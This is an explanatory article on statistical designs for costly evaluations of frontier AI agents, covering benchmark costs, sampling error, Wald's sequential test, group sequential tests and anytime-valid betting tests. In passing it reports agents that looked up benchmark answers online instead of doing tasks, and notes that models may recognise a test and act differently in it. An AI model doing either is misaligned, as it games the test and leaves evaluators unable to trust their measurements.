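# Sequential and batch testing for expensive evaluations of frontier AI models

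## Batch and sequential designs, and what an evaluation costs

An evaluation of an AI model is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the model's answers. Developers, government institutes and independent research groups use evaluations to estimate what a model can do, how reliably it does it, and whether it has abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, that call for safeguards before release. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, increasingly work as agents, taking many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line before they submit an answer. One such task can last for hours and cost hundreds of dollars. Evaluators therefore can't repeat a test enough times to make random variation negligible, and must decide how to allocate a limited number of attempts.

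An evaluator can either settle the whole test in advance or look at results as they arrive and adjust the rest of the test to them. Factory inspectors and designers of clinical trials have used both approaches for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from their fields.

### The two designs

An item is one question or task in an evaluation. A run is one attempt by a model at one item, from prompt to score. An item can have several runs, because a language model's answers usually involve some chance, and the model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A full pass over a benchmark (a published set of items with a fixed scoring method) contains at least one run for every item. Published price lists often use "run" for a full pass, so readers can easily misread the prices by a factor of a hundred or more.

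In a batch design, the evaluator fixes the items, the number of runs and the analysis before seeing any results. In a sequential design, the evaluator uses the results so far to decide what to run next or whether to stop. Many practical designs are divided into rounds. In each round, the evaluator carries out a group of runs in parallel and then looks at the results. A batch design has one round, while a design in which the evaluator looks at the results after every run has as many rounds as runs.

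The largest public record of agent tests is close to a pure batch design. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) carried out 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Flash-HELM, a procedure for ranking ordinary question-answering models, is sequential. It gives every model a cheap, coarse test first, then runs the expensive, detailed test only on the models that did best.

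Sequential designs differ in which parts of the test the results can change. The simplest designs use the results to decide when to stop. An evaluator who has budgeted for 200 runs may stop after 80 if the model has failed nearly all of them. But an evaluator who checks often and stops as soon as the results look convincing will be wrong more often than the stated error rate implies, because a lucky or unlucky streak can end the test early.

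Evaluators can also use earlier results to choose the next item. If a model has just solved several hard tasks, the evaluator will learn almost nothing from an easy one, so a harder one is a better use of the money. But when models receive different items, their percentages of correct answers are not directly comparable, because two models with the same percentage can have very different abilities. The evaluator then needs a statistical model of item difficulty to put them on one scale.

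The most drastic change is to the test itself, such as rewording a prompt, dropping a faulty item, or replacing the software around the model. Kapoor and colleagues had to make such a change after paying for a substantial set of runs. They used a language model to help read the logs and found that one agent's software for a customer-service benchmark leaked test data, so they rightly excluded that agent's results. Statistical corrections for early stopping or item choice do not cover such a repair, because the runs before and after it measure different things. A cautious evaluator treats the earlier runs as a pilot and counts only those made after the change.

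### Money, waiting time and secret items

Those 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, an average of roughly $1.84 each, but costs vary widely. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a Hugging Face article that collects prices from many benchmarks, lists $2,829 for the most expensive pass over GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web search and reasoning, before discounts for reusing cached text. The cheapest pass cost $7.80. PaperBench, in which an agent must replicate twenty machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 a pass. Most of that is the $400 per paper for running the agent's model, and grading adds $66 per paper even with an inexpensive model as the judge.

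The article's figures for five benchmarks follow, with the average cost per run calculated from them. The ranges come from differences in the model and the software around it.

| Benchmark | Items in one pass | Cost of one pass | Average cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web (web tasks) | 300 | $5 to $1,610 | $0.02 to $5.37 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research results) | 45 | $2 to $510 | $0.04 to $11 |
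| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software faults) | 50 | $4 to $1,600 | $0.08 to $32 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | 75 | about $5,500 | about $73 |
| PaperBench (replicating papers) | 20 | about $9,500 | about $475 |

Part of the spread in cost comes from the price of the model. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. Another part comes from the scaffold, the program that passes the task to the model, gives it tools and limits how long it can continue. Exgentic, a $22,000 study comparing agent configurations, found a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks. More expensive configurations are not reliably better. On GAIA, one agent built on OpenAI's o3 model solved 28.5% of the tasks for $2,828, while a different agent solved 57.6% for $1,686. These 2025 prices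 will become outdated. A more lasting consequence of the spread is that a budget in dollars does not determine a sample size, because the same $10,000 may buy 33 times as many runs with one configuration as with another.

The price of a run also determines how much stopping early saves. An evaluator who stops after 8 of PaperBench's 20 papers saves about $5,700. Stopping 12 runs early at the leaderboard's average price saves $22, which is less than it costs to have someone check the interim results.

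Evaluators do not always pay for the tokens they use. METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from frontier models, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens for its evaluations. For such an evaluator, the scarce resource may be days of access before a release.

Evaluations also take time, and a sequential design takes longer because each round has to finish before the next one starts. Kapoor and colleagues note that a single agent benchmark can take weeks if the runs go one after another; they cut this to hours by spreading the runs over hundreds of virtual machines. A batch design can use all of that parallel capacity. A PaperBench run takes twelve hours, so twenty papers take half a day in parallel, but ten days if they are run one at a time with a look at the results after each. On MLE-bench,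 where each attempt lasts twenty-four hours, seventy-five attempts take one day in parallel and seventy-five days one at a time.

Third, each use of a held-out test item risks exposing it. Evaluators keep these items secret from developers so that a good score reflects ability rather than familiarity with the answers. Testing through the developer's own interface sends each item's text to the developer's servers, and an agent with web access may leave traces of the item elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that searched for a public benchmark on Hugging Face and looked up the answer instead of doing the task. *AI Agents That Matter*, an earlier study by Kapoor and others, examined 17 agent benchmarks and found that 7 had no held-out set and another 5 held out the wrong kind of tasks for the generality they claimed to measure.

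If an evaluator has 100 secret items and a sequential test reaches its answer after 40, the other 60 stay secret because nobody has run them, and they can be used to test the next model. When items take experts weeks to write, preserving them can matter more than saving on computing charges.

### How much a number of runs can tell

Before counting runs, the evaluator has to say what they are meant to estimate. Usually it is a success rate, p: the probability that the model solves an item drawn at random from some wider class of tasks, such as "software faults of this kind". The observed fraction of successes in n runs is an estimate of p, and it varies by chance from one sample to another. If the runs are independent, the typical size of that variation, the standard error, is

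standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

Runs are independent when, for a given true rate p, the outcome of one provides no information about the outcome of another. The standard error of the rate estimated from n independent runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of the time the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of p. This margin is widest at p = 0.5, where it is about plus or minus 31 percentage points with 10 runs, 10 points with 100 runs, and 5 points with 400 runs. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many runs and four times the money.

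Many published differences are smaller than these margins. On the 300 tasks of Online Mind2Web, one agent scored 40% at a cost of $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171, about a ninth of the cost. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, the margin on their difference is about 8 points, four times the difference itself, so the gap in accuracy may well be luck. Because both agents faced the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison could narrow the margin somewhat.

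The formula is also unreliable when the observed success rate is near 0% or 100%. This is a problem for tests of dangerous abilities, where the evaluator hopes to see no successes. After 0 successes in 10 runs, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a model with a true success rate of 26% would fail all 10 runs in about 5% of such tests.

Evaluators often need a decision more than an estimate, such as whether a model solves more than half of a set of tasks. The test can be wrong in two ways. A false positive declares the model above the threshold when it is not, and a false negative misses a model that is above it. Power is the probability that the test detects a model whose true success rate exceeds the threshold by a stated amount. Suppose the evaluator makes 10 runs and declares the model above 50% if at least 8 succeed. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% passes in 5.5% of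 tests, a false positive rate many would accept. But a model with a true rate of 70% passes in only 38% of tests, so the evaluator will usually miss it. With 100 runs and at least 59 successes required, the false positive rate is about 4% and the power against the same model is about 99%.

Smaller differences are much more expensive to detect. Detecting a true rate of 60% with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate takes about 153 independent runs, while detecting a true rate of 55% takes about 616. At $475 a run, that is roughly $73,000 and $293,000 respectively. Because of costs like these, evaluators are interested in sequential tests, which try to reach the same error rates with fewer runs on average.

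These calculations assume that runs are independent, which is often not quite true of agent tests. A website outage or a faulty test machine can spoil many runs at once. The Hugging Face article cites test environment errors in roughly 40% of runs on two of the leaderboard's benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues also found that some providers switch to a different model under the same name without notice. This is unlikely to affect a batch that finishes in an afternoon, but a sequential test that lasts three weeks may average results from two different models.

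### New items and repeated items

The most common violation of independence comes from evaluators running the same item several times and counting each run as a new observation. Runs of the same item share its difficulty, so if the first succeeds, the second probably will too.

Take a class of tasks of which half are easy for a certain model, with a 90% chance of success on each run, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The overall success rate is 50%. The variance of a single run, p(1 − p) = 0.25, then splits into two parts. Variation between items, the spread of 0.9 and 0.1 around their average, accounts for 0.16. Variation within items, the chance element from one attempt to the next, accounts for the other 0.09. With m items drawn at random and r runs of each,

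variance of the estimate = 0.16/m + 0.09/(m × r).

Repeats shrink only the right-hand term. With the total held at 100 runs, the choice of m and r makes a great difference:

| Items | Runs of each | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 points | ± 10 points |
| 50 | 2 | 6.4 points | ± 13 points |
| 20 | 5 | 9.4 points | ± 18 points |
| 10 | 10 | 13.0 points | ± 25 points |

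A hundred runs on ten items give about as much precision here as 15 independent runs. Even an unlimited number of repeats would leave the standard error at 12.6 points, because the evaluator might have drawn seven easy items and three hard ones. The loss depends on how much the model's success rate varies between items. A repeat would be as informative as a new item if the model had the same 50% chance on every item, and would add no information if the model always solved some items and never solved the others.

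Real benchmarks lie between those cases. On τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark behind one of the leaderboard's nine tests, an agent that succeeds in 60% of single runs may succeed in all eight runs on only 25% of the tasks. That figure would be below 2% if every task had the same 60% chance of success, and 60% if the agent got the same result on every run of a task. So the tasks differ a good deal in difficulty, and the agent is also erratic on many of them.

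A common piece of advice is to run every item several times. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* treats eight runs of everything as the standard for a statistically credible evaluation, which would raise the leaderboard's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000 and one agent's PaperBench bill to more than $75,000. Repeats are necessary for measuring how consistent an agent is on a given task. They are also the right choice when only the specific items tested matter, such as a handful of dangerous procedures, because variation between items then doesn't contribute to the margin of error. They are poor value for estimating the success rate on a wider class of tasks. In a pass-or-fail test of twenty items with the mixture of difficulty above, going from one run of each item to eight narrows the margin from 22 points to 18, for eight times the money.

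New items are statistically better than repeats, but someone has to write them, and using them depletes the stock of secret items. An evaluator with plenty of computing credit and few secret items may reasonably choose repeats, provided the reported margin comes from the two-part formula. How far agent benchmarks can be shortened and still be useful for comparison is a separate, empirical question.

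### Errors that more runs do not reduce

Everything so far concerns sampling error, the gap between the score in a finite test and the score the same test would yield if it ran forever. That long-run score can also differ from what the evaluator wants to measure. For example, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the original airline tasks in τ-bench. Four hundred independent runs would put its score at 38%, give or take 5 points, even though the agent lacks the ability being tested. Agents that look up the answers also inflate their scores. A model that recognises a test and behaves differently in it can shift the score in either direction.

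In statistical terms this is bias, and it adds to sampling error by the rule

average squared error = bias² + p(1 − p)/n.

Only the right-hand term contains n. If test behaviour differs from ordinary behaviour by 10 points and p is 0.5, a test of 100 independent runs has a typical error (the square root of that sum) of 11.2 points. With 400 runs, the error falls to 10.3 points. It stays above 10 points however many runs are added, whether in one batch or in many rounds.

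## Stopping rules planned before the first run

An evaluator who checks results early can often finish a test with fewer runs. Stopping early is valid only if the evaluator decided before the first run when to check and which results would end the test.

### Repeated looks and false positives

Suppose a model's true success rate on some class of tasks is 50%, and an evaluator tests whether it differs from 50%. With one test at the 5% level after 200 runs, the evaluator wrongly finds a difference about 5% of the time. If the evaluator applies the same test after 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200 runs, and stops at the first significant result, the false positive rate rises to about 14%. This is lower than the 23% that five tests on separate data would give, because each test reuses all the earlier runs and false positives therefore tend to occur together.

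In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the effect of repeated testing for three kinds of data, including success-or-failure data. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the false positive rate for normally distributed data as 8% with two looks at the data, 14% with five, 19% with ten, 25% with twenty and 53% with a thousand. If the looks continue indefinitely, a false positive is eventually certain.

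Checking results before an evaluation ends does no harm if nothing depends on what the evaluator sees. The error comes from stopping when the results look good, and people do this without thinking of it as a method. Pocock reports a survey of 40 cancer trials in which 33 teams had analysed their results during the trial. Of the 38 teams that answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Model scores usually appear in a log as the runs finish, so an evaluator can check early results even more easily than a clinician can.

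An evaluator who fixes the number and timing of looks at the data in advance can choose thresholds that keep the error rate of the whole procedure, not just of each look, at the stated level. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson insisted that a trial's protocol should state both the number and the timing in advance.

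### A batch test of 20% against 50%

Suppose an evaluator must decide whether a model solves 20% or 50% of a class of tasks, because some safeguards are needed only at the higher rate. The evaluator accepts a 10% probability (α) of a false positive, declaring 50% when the rate is 20%, and a 10% probability (β) of a false negative, declaring 20% when the rate is 50%.

The usual formula for a batch test treats the number of successes as normally distributed. With p₀ = 0.2, p₁ = 0.5 and z = 1.28, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 10% of the time, it gives

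n = [ z(√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]² = [ 1.28 × (0.4 + 0.5) / 0.3 ]² ≈ 14.8,

or 15 runs. In fact, 15 runs are not enough. The evaluator can only set the threshold at a whole number of successes, and with 15 runs neither candidate works. Requiring 5 successes gives 16% false positives, and requiring 6 gives 15% false negatives. Exact binomial probabilities show that the smallest adequate batch has 19 runs. Declaring 50% after at least 7 successes then gives 6.8% false positives and 8.4% false negatives. An evaluator who could live with 10.5% false negatives could manage with 16.

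### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald developed a way to answer the same question one run at a time. He developed it for testing military equipment and described it publicly in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). His sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) tracks how much better one hypothesis explains the results than the other.

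The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed results if the rate is 50%, divided by their probability if the rate is 20%. Each success multiplies it by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each failure multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. After s successes and f failures,

likelihood ratio = 2.5ˢ × 0.625ᶠ.

The evaluator stops and declares 50% when the ratio reaches an upper bound A, stops and declares 20% when it falls to a lower bound B, and otherwise makes another run.

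Wald derived the bounds from the error rates. Consider all the sequences of results that end at the upper bound. Each is at least A times as probable under a rate of 50% as under a rate of 20%. Adding up their probabilities shows that the test declares 50% at least A times as often when that is right as when it is wrong, so 1 − β ≥ Aα. The same argument at the lower bound gives β ≤ B(1 − α). Treating both as equalities,

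A = (1 − β)/α = 0.9/0.1 = 9 and B = β/(1 − α) = 0.1/0.9 = 1/9.

A test might produce a failure, two successes, another failure and two more successes. The ratio moves from 1 to 0.63, 1.6, 3.9, 2.4, 6.1 and 15.3, so the evaluator stops after six runs and declares a success rate of 50%. Three successes in a row at the start would also be enough (15.6), as would five failures in a row for the opposite verdict (0.095). Each success adds two to the number of failures needed for that opposite verdict.

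The expected number of runs can be calculated using logarithms, which turn the multiplications into additions. A success adds 0.916 to the logarithm of the ratio, a failure subtracts 0.470, and the bounds lie at plus and minus 2.197. The expected number of runs is the average total when the test stops divided by the average change per run. If the true rate is 50%, the average change is 0.5 × 0.916 − 0.5 × 0.470 = 0.223. The total ends near +2.197 in 90% of tests and near −2.197 in 10%, an average of 1.758, so the expected number of runs is 1.758/0.223, or 7.9. If the true rate is 20%, the average change is −0.193 and the expected number of runs is 9.1.

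These stopping rules assume independent runs, so each run should use a new item, and the items should come in random order. Order hardly matters in a batch that covers the whole benchmark, but an evaluator who runs a sequential test from easy items to hard ones may stop after three easy items and conclude that a weak model is strong.

### Overshoot, long tests and exaggerated scores

Wald's figures of 8 to 9 runs are slightly too low, because the ratio rarely lands exactly on a bound. For example, three successes raise the ratio to 15.6 when 9 would have been enough. This excess, called overshoot, makes the test somewhat longer and more accurate than planned. Adding up the probabilities of all possible sequences gives an expected 9.4 runs at a true rate of 50% and 10.5 at 20%, with 8.4% false negatives and 7.7% false positives. The expected number of runs is still about half the exact batch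 of 19. At PaperBench's $475 a run, the expected saving is between $4,000 and $4,600.

These are averages, and individual tests can be much longer. When the true rate is 20% or 50%, about one test in ten is still undecided after 19 runs. The worst case is a rate of about 34%, where neither hypothesis is correct and the effects of successes and failures on the ratio cancel out on average. The test then takes about 14 runs on average, but 24% of tests go past 19 runs and between 4% and 5% go past 40. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that this may be why the method never became common in randomised clinical trials. It overstates the problem by describing the procedure as "bound to continue infinitely" in such cases. An SPRT on independent runs always ends eventually, but it may not end within an evaluator's fixed budget.

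Capping the number of runs solves most of the problem. Suppose the evaluator sets a cap of 30 runs and, if the test reaches it, accepts whichever hypothesis the ratio favours. The error rates become 7.9% and 9.2%, still within the 10% allowed, and the average number of runs falls slightly.

Early stopping also biases the observed success rate, which matters if the evaluator publishes that rate along with the verdict. Tests that stop early in favor of 50% tend to do so after a run of successes, such as three out of three. When this SPRT ends, the observed rate averages 59% if the true rate is 50%, and 16% if the true rate is 20%. The verdicts still have the error rates stated above, but the raw percentages exaggerate the difference between strong and weak models, so anyone who wants to estimate the true rate has to correct for the stopping rule.

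### What the optimality result covers

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that the SPRT needs the fewest runs on average under both hypotheses, among all tests whose two error probabilities are no larger than its own and whose expected number of runs is finite. Such a test therefore cannot use fewer runs on average than the SPRT at 50%, even if it uses more at 20%.

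The theorem requires independent runs with the same distribution and two simple hypotheses, each specifying one exact success rate. It covers only the average number of runs, not the maximum, and doesn't address true rates between the two hypotheses. Weiss in 1962 and Lorden in 1976, both listed in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, therefore looked for tests that minimize the largest expected sample size.

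For a model evaluation, the exact hypotheses are the harder condition to accept, because a model's true rate could be something other than 20% or 50%. In practice, the evaluator picks two rates that would call for different decisions and accepts either verdict if the true rate falls between them. When the true rate is outside that range, the test usually needs fewer runs. It takes about 5 runs on average for a model with a true rate of 70%, and about 7 for one with a true rate of 10%.

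The theorem also does not account for time spent waiting for results, so an evaluator with many machines may prefer a test with a few large groups of runs, even if it uses more runs in total.

### Tests in two stages

The smallest change to the 19-run batch is curtailment, which means stopping as soon as the remaining runs cannot change the verdict. Because the threshold is 7 successes, testing stops at the seventh success or at the thirteenth failure, when at most 6 successes are possible. Curtailment leaves both error rates unchanged and reduces the expected number of runs to 13.7 at a true success rate of 50% and 16.0 at 20%.

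Factory inspectors saved on testing by taking a second sample only if the first was equivocal, as the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* describes. Richard Simon adapted the idea in 1989 for early trials of cancer drugs, where the main concern was to drop useless drugs quickly. His design can stop a trial after the first stage only for a poor result. A good result leads to the second stage, because further data on a promising drug are worth having.

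Simon proposed two ways to choose the stage sizes and cutoffs. His "optimal" design minimises the expected sample size when the success rate is low, and his "minimax" design minimises the maximum sample size. For distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 50% one, the same design does both. The evaluator makes 10 runs and concludes that the rate is 20% if at most 2 succeed. Otherwise, the evaluator makes 7 more runs and concludes that the rate is 50% if at least 6 of the 17 succeed. If the true rate is 20%, testing stops after the first stage 68% of the time, so the expected number of runs is 10 + 0.32 × 7, or 12.3. If the true rate is 50%, the expected number is 16.6.

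The maximum of 17 is smaller than the batch of 19 because the first stage reduces false positives. A single batch of 17 with a threshold of 6 has a false positive rate of 10.6%, just above the target. The first stage lowers this to 9.4% by removing some weak models that would have recovered by luck and passed, but it raises the false negative rate from 7.2% to 9.6%.

The exact figures for the five designs are:

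| Design | Maximum runs | Expected runs at 20% | Expected runs at 50% | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 19 | 19 | 19 | 6.8% | 8.4% |
| Batch with curtailment | 19 | 16.0 | 13.7 | 6.8% | 8.4% |
| Simon's two stages | 17 | 12.3 | 16.6 | 9.4% | 9.6% |
| SPRT | no limit | 10.5 | 9.4 | 7.7% | 8.4% |
| SPRT capped at 30 | 30 | 10.3 | 9.2 | 7.9% | 9.2% |

If the evaluator expects most models to be weak, the two-stage design saves most of the runs that the SPRT would save, with one look at the data instead of about ten. It saves few runs on strong models, but an evaluator may want the extra runs on those anyway.

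### Group sequential tests

Larger tests can include several looks at the results. In a group sequential test, the evaluator divides the runs into groups, plans a look after each, and sets stricter thresholds to keep the overall false positive rate at the chosen level. The two classic versions differ in how strict the threshold is at each look.

Pocock's version uses the same threshold at every look. To keep an overall level of 5%, it requires a p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no real difference) below 2.94% with two looks, 1.82% with four, 1.58% with five and 1.06% with ten. Pocock gives the example of a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. After five looks, 34% of patients had responded to one and 53% to the other, which gives a p-value of about 4%. That would have been significant in a batch trial, but it was above the 1.58% threshold for five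 planned looks, and Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

The O'Brien-Fleming version starts with a very high threshold and lowers it at each look. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) gives the threshold at look j of K equally spaced looks as c√(K/j) standard errors, where c is a constant chosen to give the right overall error rate. With four looks, c is 2.02 and the thresholds are 4.05, 2.86, 2.34 and 2.02 standard errors, while Pocock's threshold is 2.36 at every look.

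For a test of whether a model's success rate differs from 50%, with looks after every 50 runs, the evaluator would stop and report a higher rate at these numbers of successes:

| Runs so far | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34 | 40 |
| 100 | 62 | 65 |
| 150 | 90 | 90 |
| 200 | 117 | 115 |

In the O'Brien-Fleming column, the threshold at every look is 15 successes more than half the runs, which means 40 of 50 or 115 of 200. An early result must therefore be overwhelming to end the test, but at the last look the evaluator needs only one more success than the 114 required in a batch test of 200 runs. Pocock's version stops sooner when the difference is clear, but its threshold at the last look is higher.

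Stricter thresholds make the test less likely to detect a real difference, so the evaluator has to allow for more runs at the outset. SAS's *The SEQDESIGN Procedure*, the manual of a statistical software package, calculates how many more for a two-sided test with four looks, a 5% false positive rate and 90% power. Converted to an evaluation that would need 200 runs as a batch, its percentages come to:

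| Design | Maximum runs | Expected runs if the difference is as large as planned for | Expected runs if there is no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Pocock | 237 | 139 | 231 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 205 | 153 | 203 |

Neither version saves any runs when there is no difference, because these tests stop early only when they find one. An evaluator who mostly tests models that lack the ability in question would need more runs on average than with a batch. Such an evaluator also needs a futility rule, which is a lower threshold at which the test stops because success has become unlikely. Simon's first stage is one such rule.

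A few looks give most of the saving in expected sample size. In Pocock's calculations, when the difference is real, two looks reduce the expected size to 78% of a batch, five reduce it to 69%, and twenty to 67%. The maximum size grows from 110% of a batch with two looks to 133% with twenty. *Optimal scheduling of interim analyses in group sequential trials* (2025) finds that, when there is no effect, the extra sample size rises steeply between two and four stages and more slowly after that. Better thresholds help only a little more. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) chooses them by numerical optimisation and reports an expected sample size roughly 5–10% smaller than Pocock's.

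The fixed timetable can be awkward when runs crash or an access period ends early. Lan and DeMets solved this in 1983 with alpha spending. The evaluator treats the 5% false positive rate as a budget and decides in advance how much of it may be gone by the time a fraction t of the planned runs is complete. A schedule that closely imitates Pocock's thresholds is

α(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t).

An alpha-spending schedule sets how much of the test's allowed false positive rate, here 5%, can be used by each stage of the planned runs. A Pocock-style schedule spends 1.8 of the 5 percentage points by a quarter of the way through and 3.1 by halfway. An O'Brien-Fleming-style schedule spends less than 0.01 points by the first quarter and about 0.6 by halfway. If only 47 of the first 50 runs are usable, the evaluator calculates the fraction completed from 47 and sets the threshold to match. The number of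 looks at the data can also change, provided that the results so far do not influence when the next look takes place. Other tests remain valid without any planned total, but have somewhat less power.

Group sequential tests suit the many organisations that collect data in batches. Spotify uses them for its product experiments for this reason, according to *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* (Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2023). Model evaluations run on parallel machines produce results in much the same way.

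### Savings on 206 vision-language models

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, tried Pocock's method on 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They replayed each evaluation using stored answers from a public leaderboard to see where it would have stopped. The full benchmark had 14,400 items, and they checked whether to stop after the first 600 and then after every further 100.

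For a single model's score, stopping when the 95% interval reached plus or minus 2.5 points saved 80% of the items. (The results show that 2.5 points is half the interval's width, though the abstract calls it the full width.) A margin of 3 points needed about 15% of the benchmark, 2 points about 30%, and 1.5 points about half. Most of this saving comes from accepting less precision. With a reasonable guess at how much the scores vary, an evaluator who wanted a margin of 2.5 points could have saved as much by planning a batch of about 2,900 items. Checking the interval during the run helps when that guess is poor.

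The full benchmark was also an inefficient way to gain precision. Its overall score is the plain average of several datasets' scores, so small, noisy datasets contribute most of the uncertainty. Going from 8,000 items to all 14,400 narrowed the full interval only from 2.9 points to 2.7. Arviv and colleagues recommend enlarging the small datasets instead.

Checking results early matters more when comparing models, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance how far apart they are. Arviv and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs from the top 50 models, stopping when a difference became significant. This usually saved at least 60% of the items for pairs more than 2 points apart. It typically saved nothing for pairs less than 1.2 points apart, since even the full benchmark could not separate them. Also allowing the test to stop once two models were clearly within 2 points of each other saved some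 items. Evaluators who use this rule are asking whether the difference is large enough to matter, which is often what someone choosing a model needs to know.

In the comparison by Arviv and colleagues, the sequential method separated 76% of the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 items separated 55%. But the sequential method could use all 14,400 items for a difficult pair, twelve times as many as the fixed sample, so much of its advantage may come from having more data. In a footnote, Arviv and colleagues say that the fixed-size test is statistically more powerful and more reliable per sample, as theory predicts, because each extra look at the data requires a stricter threshold. Comparing the sequential method with a fixed sample equal to its average size would show how much the looks themselves contribute.

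They also argue that users cannot see when a fixed sample has failed to separate two models. This is true when an evaluator publishes only a score, but if the evaluator also reports the margin of error, users can see the failure as easily as they could with a sequential test.

The 76% also comes from 1,000 separate tests with no correction for their number, a simplification that Arviv and colleagues acknowledge. Pocock's thresholds control the error from looking repeatedly at one pair, but not the error from testing many pairs. If no two models differed, 1,000 tests at the 5% level would still find a difference in about 50 pairs. An evaluator who wanted to publish a ranking would need a stricter threshold for each pair, and so more items.

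Sorting models by a threshold avoids much of this testing. In another simulation, Arviv and colleagues dropped any model that scored below 60 points and measured the rest to within 2 points. The procedure dropped 86 models early and used 30% of the items needed to evaluate all the models in full.

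## Tests that stay valid whenever the evaluator stops

A group sequential test needs a plan for when to analyze the results, and evaluators can't always keep to one. A developer may extend the access period, the money may run out, or the team may decide to buy more runs after a close result. Anytime-valid tests keep their false positive rate in all these cases because their guarantee covers every possible stopping point. However, they usually need more runs than a planned test to detect the same difference.

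### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

Suppose the hypothesis is that a model solves at most 20% of a class of tasks. A bettor who doubts this starts with 1 unit of money and, before seeing the result of each run, bets that the model will succeed. A winning bet returns five times the stake, which is fair if the success rate is exactly 20%. If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, so a large profit is evidence against it.

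The bettor's wealth is an e-process. An e-process for a hypothesis is a running quantity that starts at 1, never falls below zero, depends only on the results so far, and, if the hypothesis is true, has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping point.

Let the bettor stake 37.5% of the current wealth on success in every run. A success multiplies the wealth by 0.625 + 5 × 0.375 = 2.5, and a failure multiplies it by 0.625. These are the factors from the SPRT of 20% against 50%, because a likelihood ratio is itself a fair bet. If the true rate is p, the expected factor is 2.5p + 0.625(1 − p), which is 1 at p = 0.2 and less than 1 at any lower rate. Six runs might go as follows:

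| Run | Result | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 2.50 |
| 2 | failure | 1.56 |
| 3 | success | 3.91 |
| 4 | success | 9.77 |
| 5 | failure | 6.10 |
| 6 | success | 15.26 |

The evaluator rejects the hypothesis at the 10% level when the wealth reaches 10, which happens here at the sixth run. The threshold comes from Ville's inequality. If the hypothesis is true,

P(the wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

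To see why, suppose the bettor quits once their wealth reaches 10. If that happened in more than 10% of tests, the average final wealth would be above 1, since wealth can't fall below zero. But the hypothesis limits that average to 1. In this example the true error rate is lower, about 6%, because the wealth usually jumps past 10 instead of landing on it.

The evaluator must choose the 10% level and the betting strategy in advance, but not the number of runs. Unlike the SPRT, this test has no lower bound at which the evaluator accepts the hypothesis. An evaluator who stops after 12 runs without rejecting the hypothesis has not accepted it, and can resume a month later with the same wealth.

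The guarantee requires that, if the hypothesis is true, each run has at most a 20% chance of success, regardless of earlier results. Randomly sampling new items from the class ensures this, provided the model's behaviour does not change during the test.

The size of the stake affects how fast the evidence grows. A bettor who stakes 37.5% is betting as if the true rate were 50%. If the true rate is 30%, the hypothesis is false but the bettor still tends to lose money, because the logarithm of the wealth falls by an average of 0.054 per run. With smaller stakes suited to a rate of 30% (factors of 1.5 and 0.875), the logarithm would rise by an average of 0.028 per run, enough for the wealth to reach 10 after 80 or more runs. Since the true rate isn't known beforehand, evaluators can keep the guarantee while either dividing the starting money among several bettors with different stakes and adding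 up their wealth, or setting each stake from the results of earlier runs.

### From a test to an interval

To estimate a success rate, an evaluator can run a separate bet against every candidate rate m. A candidate is rejected once the wealth of its bet reaches 1/α, and the interval after t runs contains the candidates not yet rejected. These intervals form a confidence sequence. They can miss the true rate only if it is rejected, and by Ville's inequality the probability of that happening at any point in the test is at most α.

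Suppose the factor against each candidate m below 50% is 0.5/m for a success and 0.5/(1 − m) for a failure. At the 10% level, the lower limit on the success rate after each of the six results above is 5%, 5%, 11.9%, 19.8%, 19.8% and 22.6%. The limit never falls, because a rejected candidate stays rejected. If the evaluator had planned exactly six runs and looked only at the end, the same four successes would have given a lower limit of 33%.

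### What the freedom to stop costs

That gap does not close in large samples. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, a study of poker-playing agents, use an approximate confidence sequence whose half-width after t runs is

σ √( 2(tρ² + 1)/(t²ρ²) × ln(√(tρ² + 1)/α) ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the results and ρ is a constant that the evaluator sets beforehand. At the 5% level, with ρ tuned to be best at the moment of stopping, this comes to about 3.03 standard errors, against 1.96 for a batch. The interval is 55% wider, and matching the batch's precision takes about 2.4 times as many runs.

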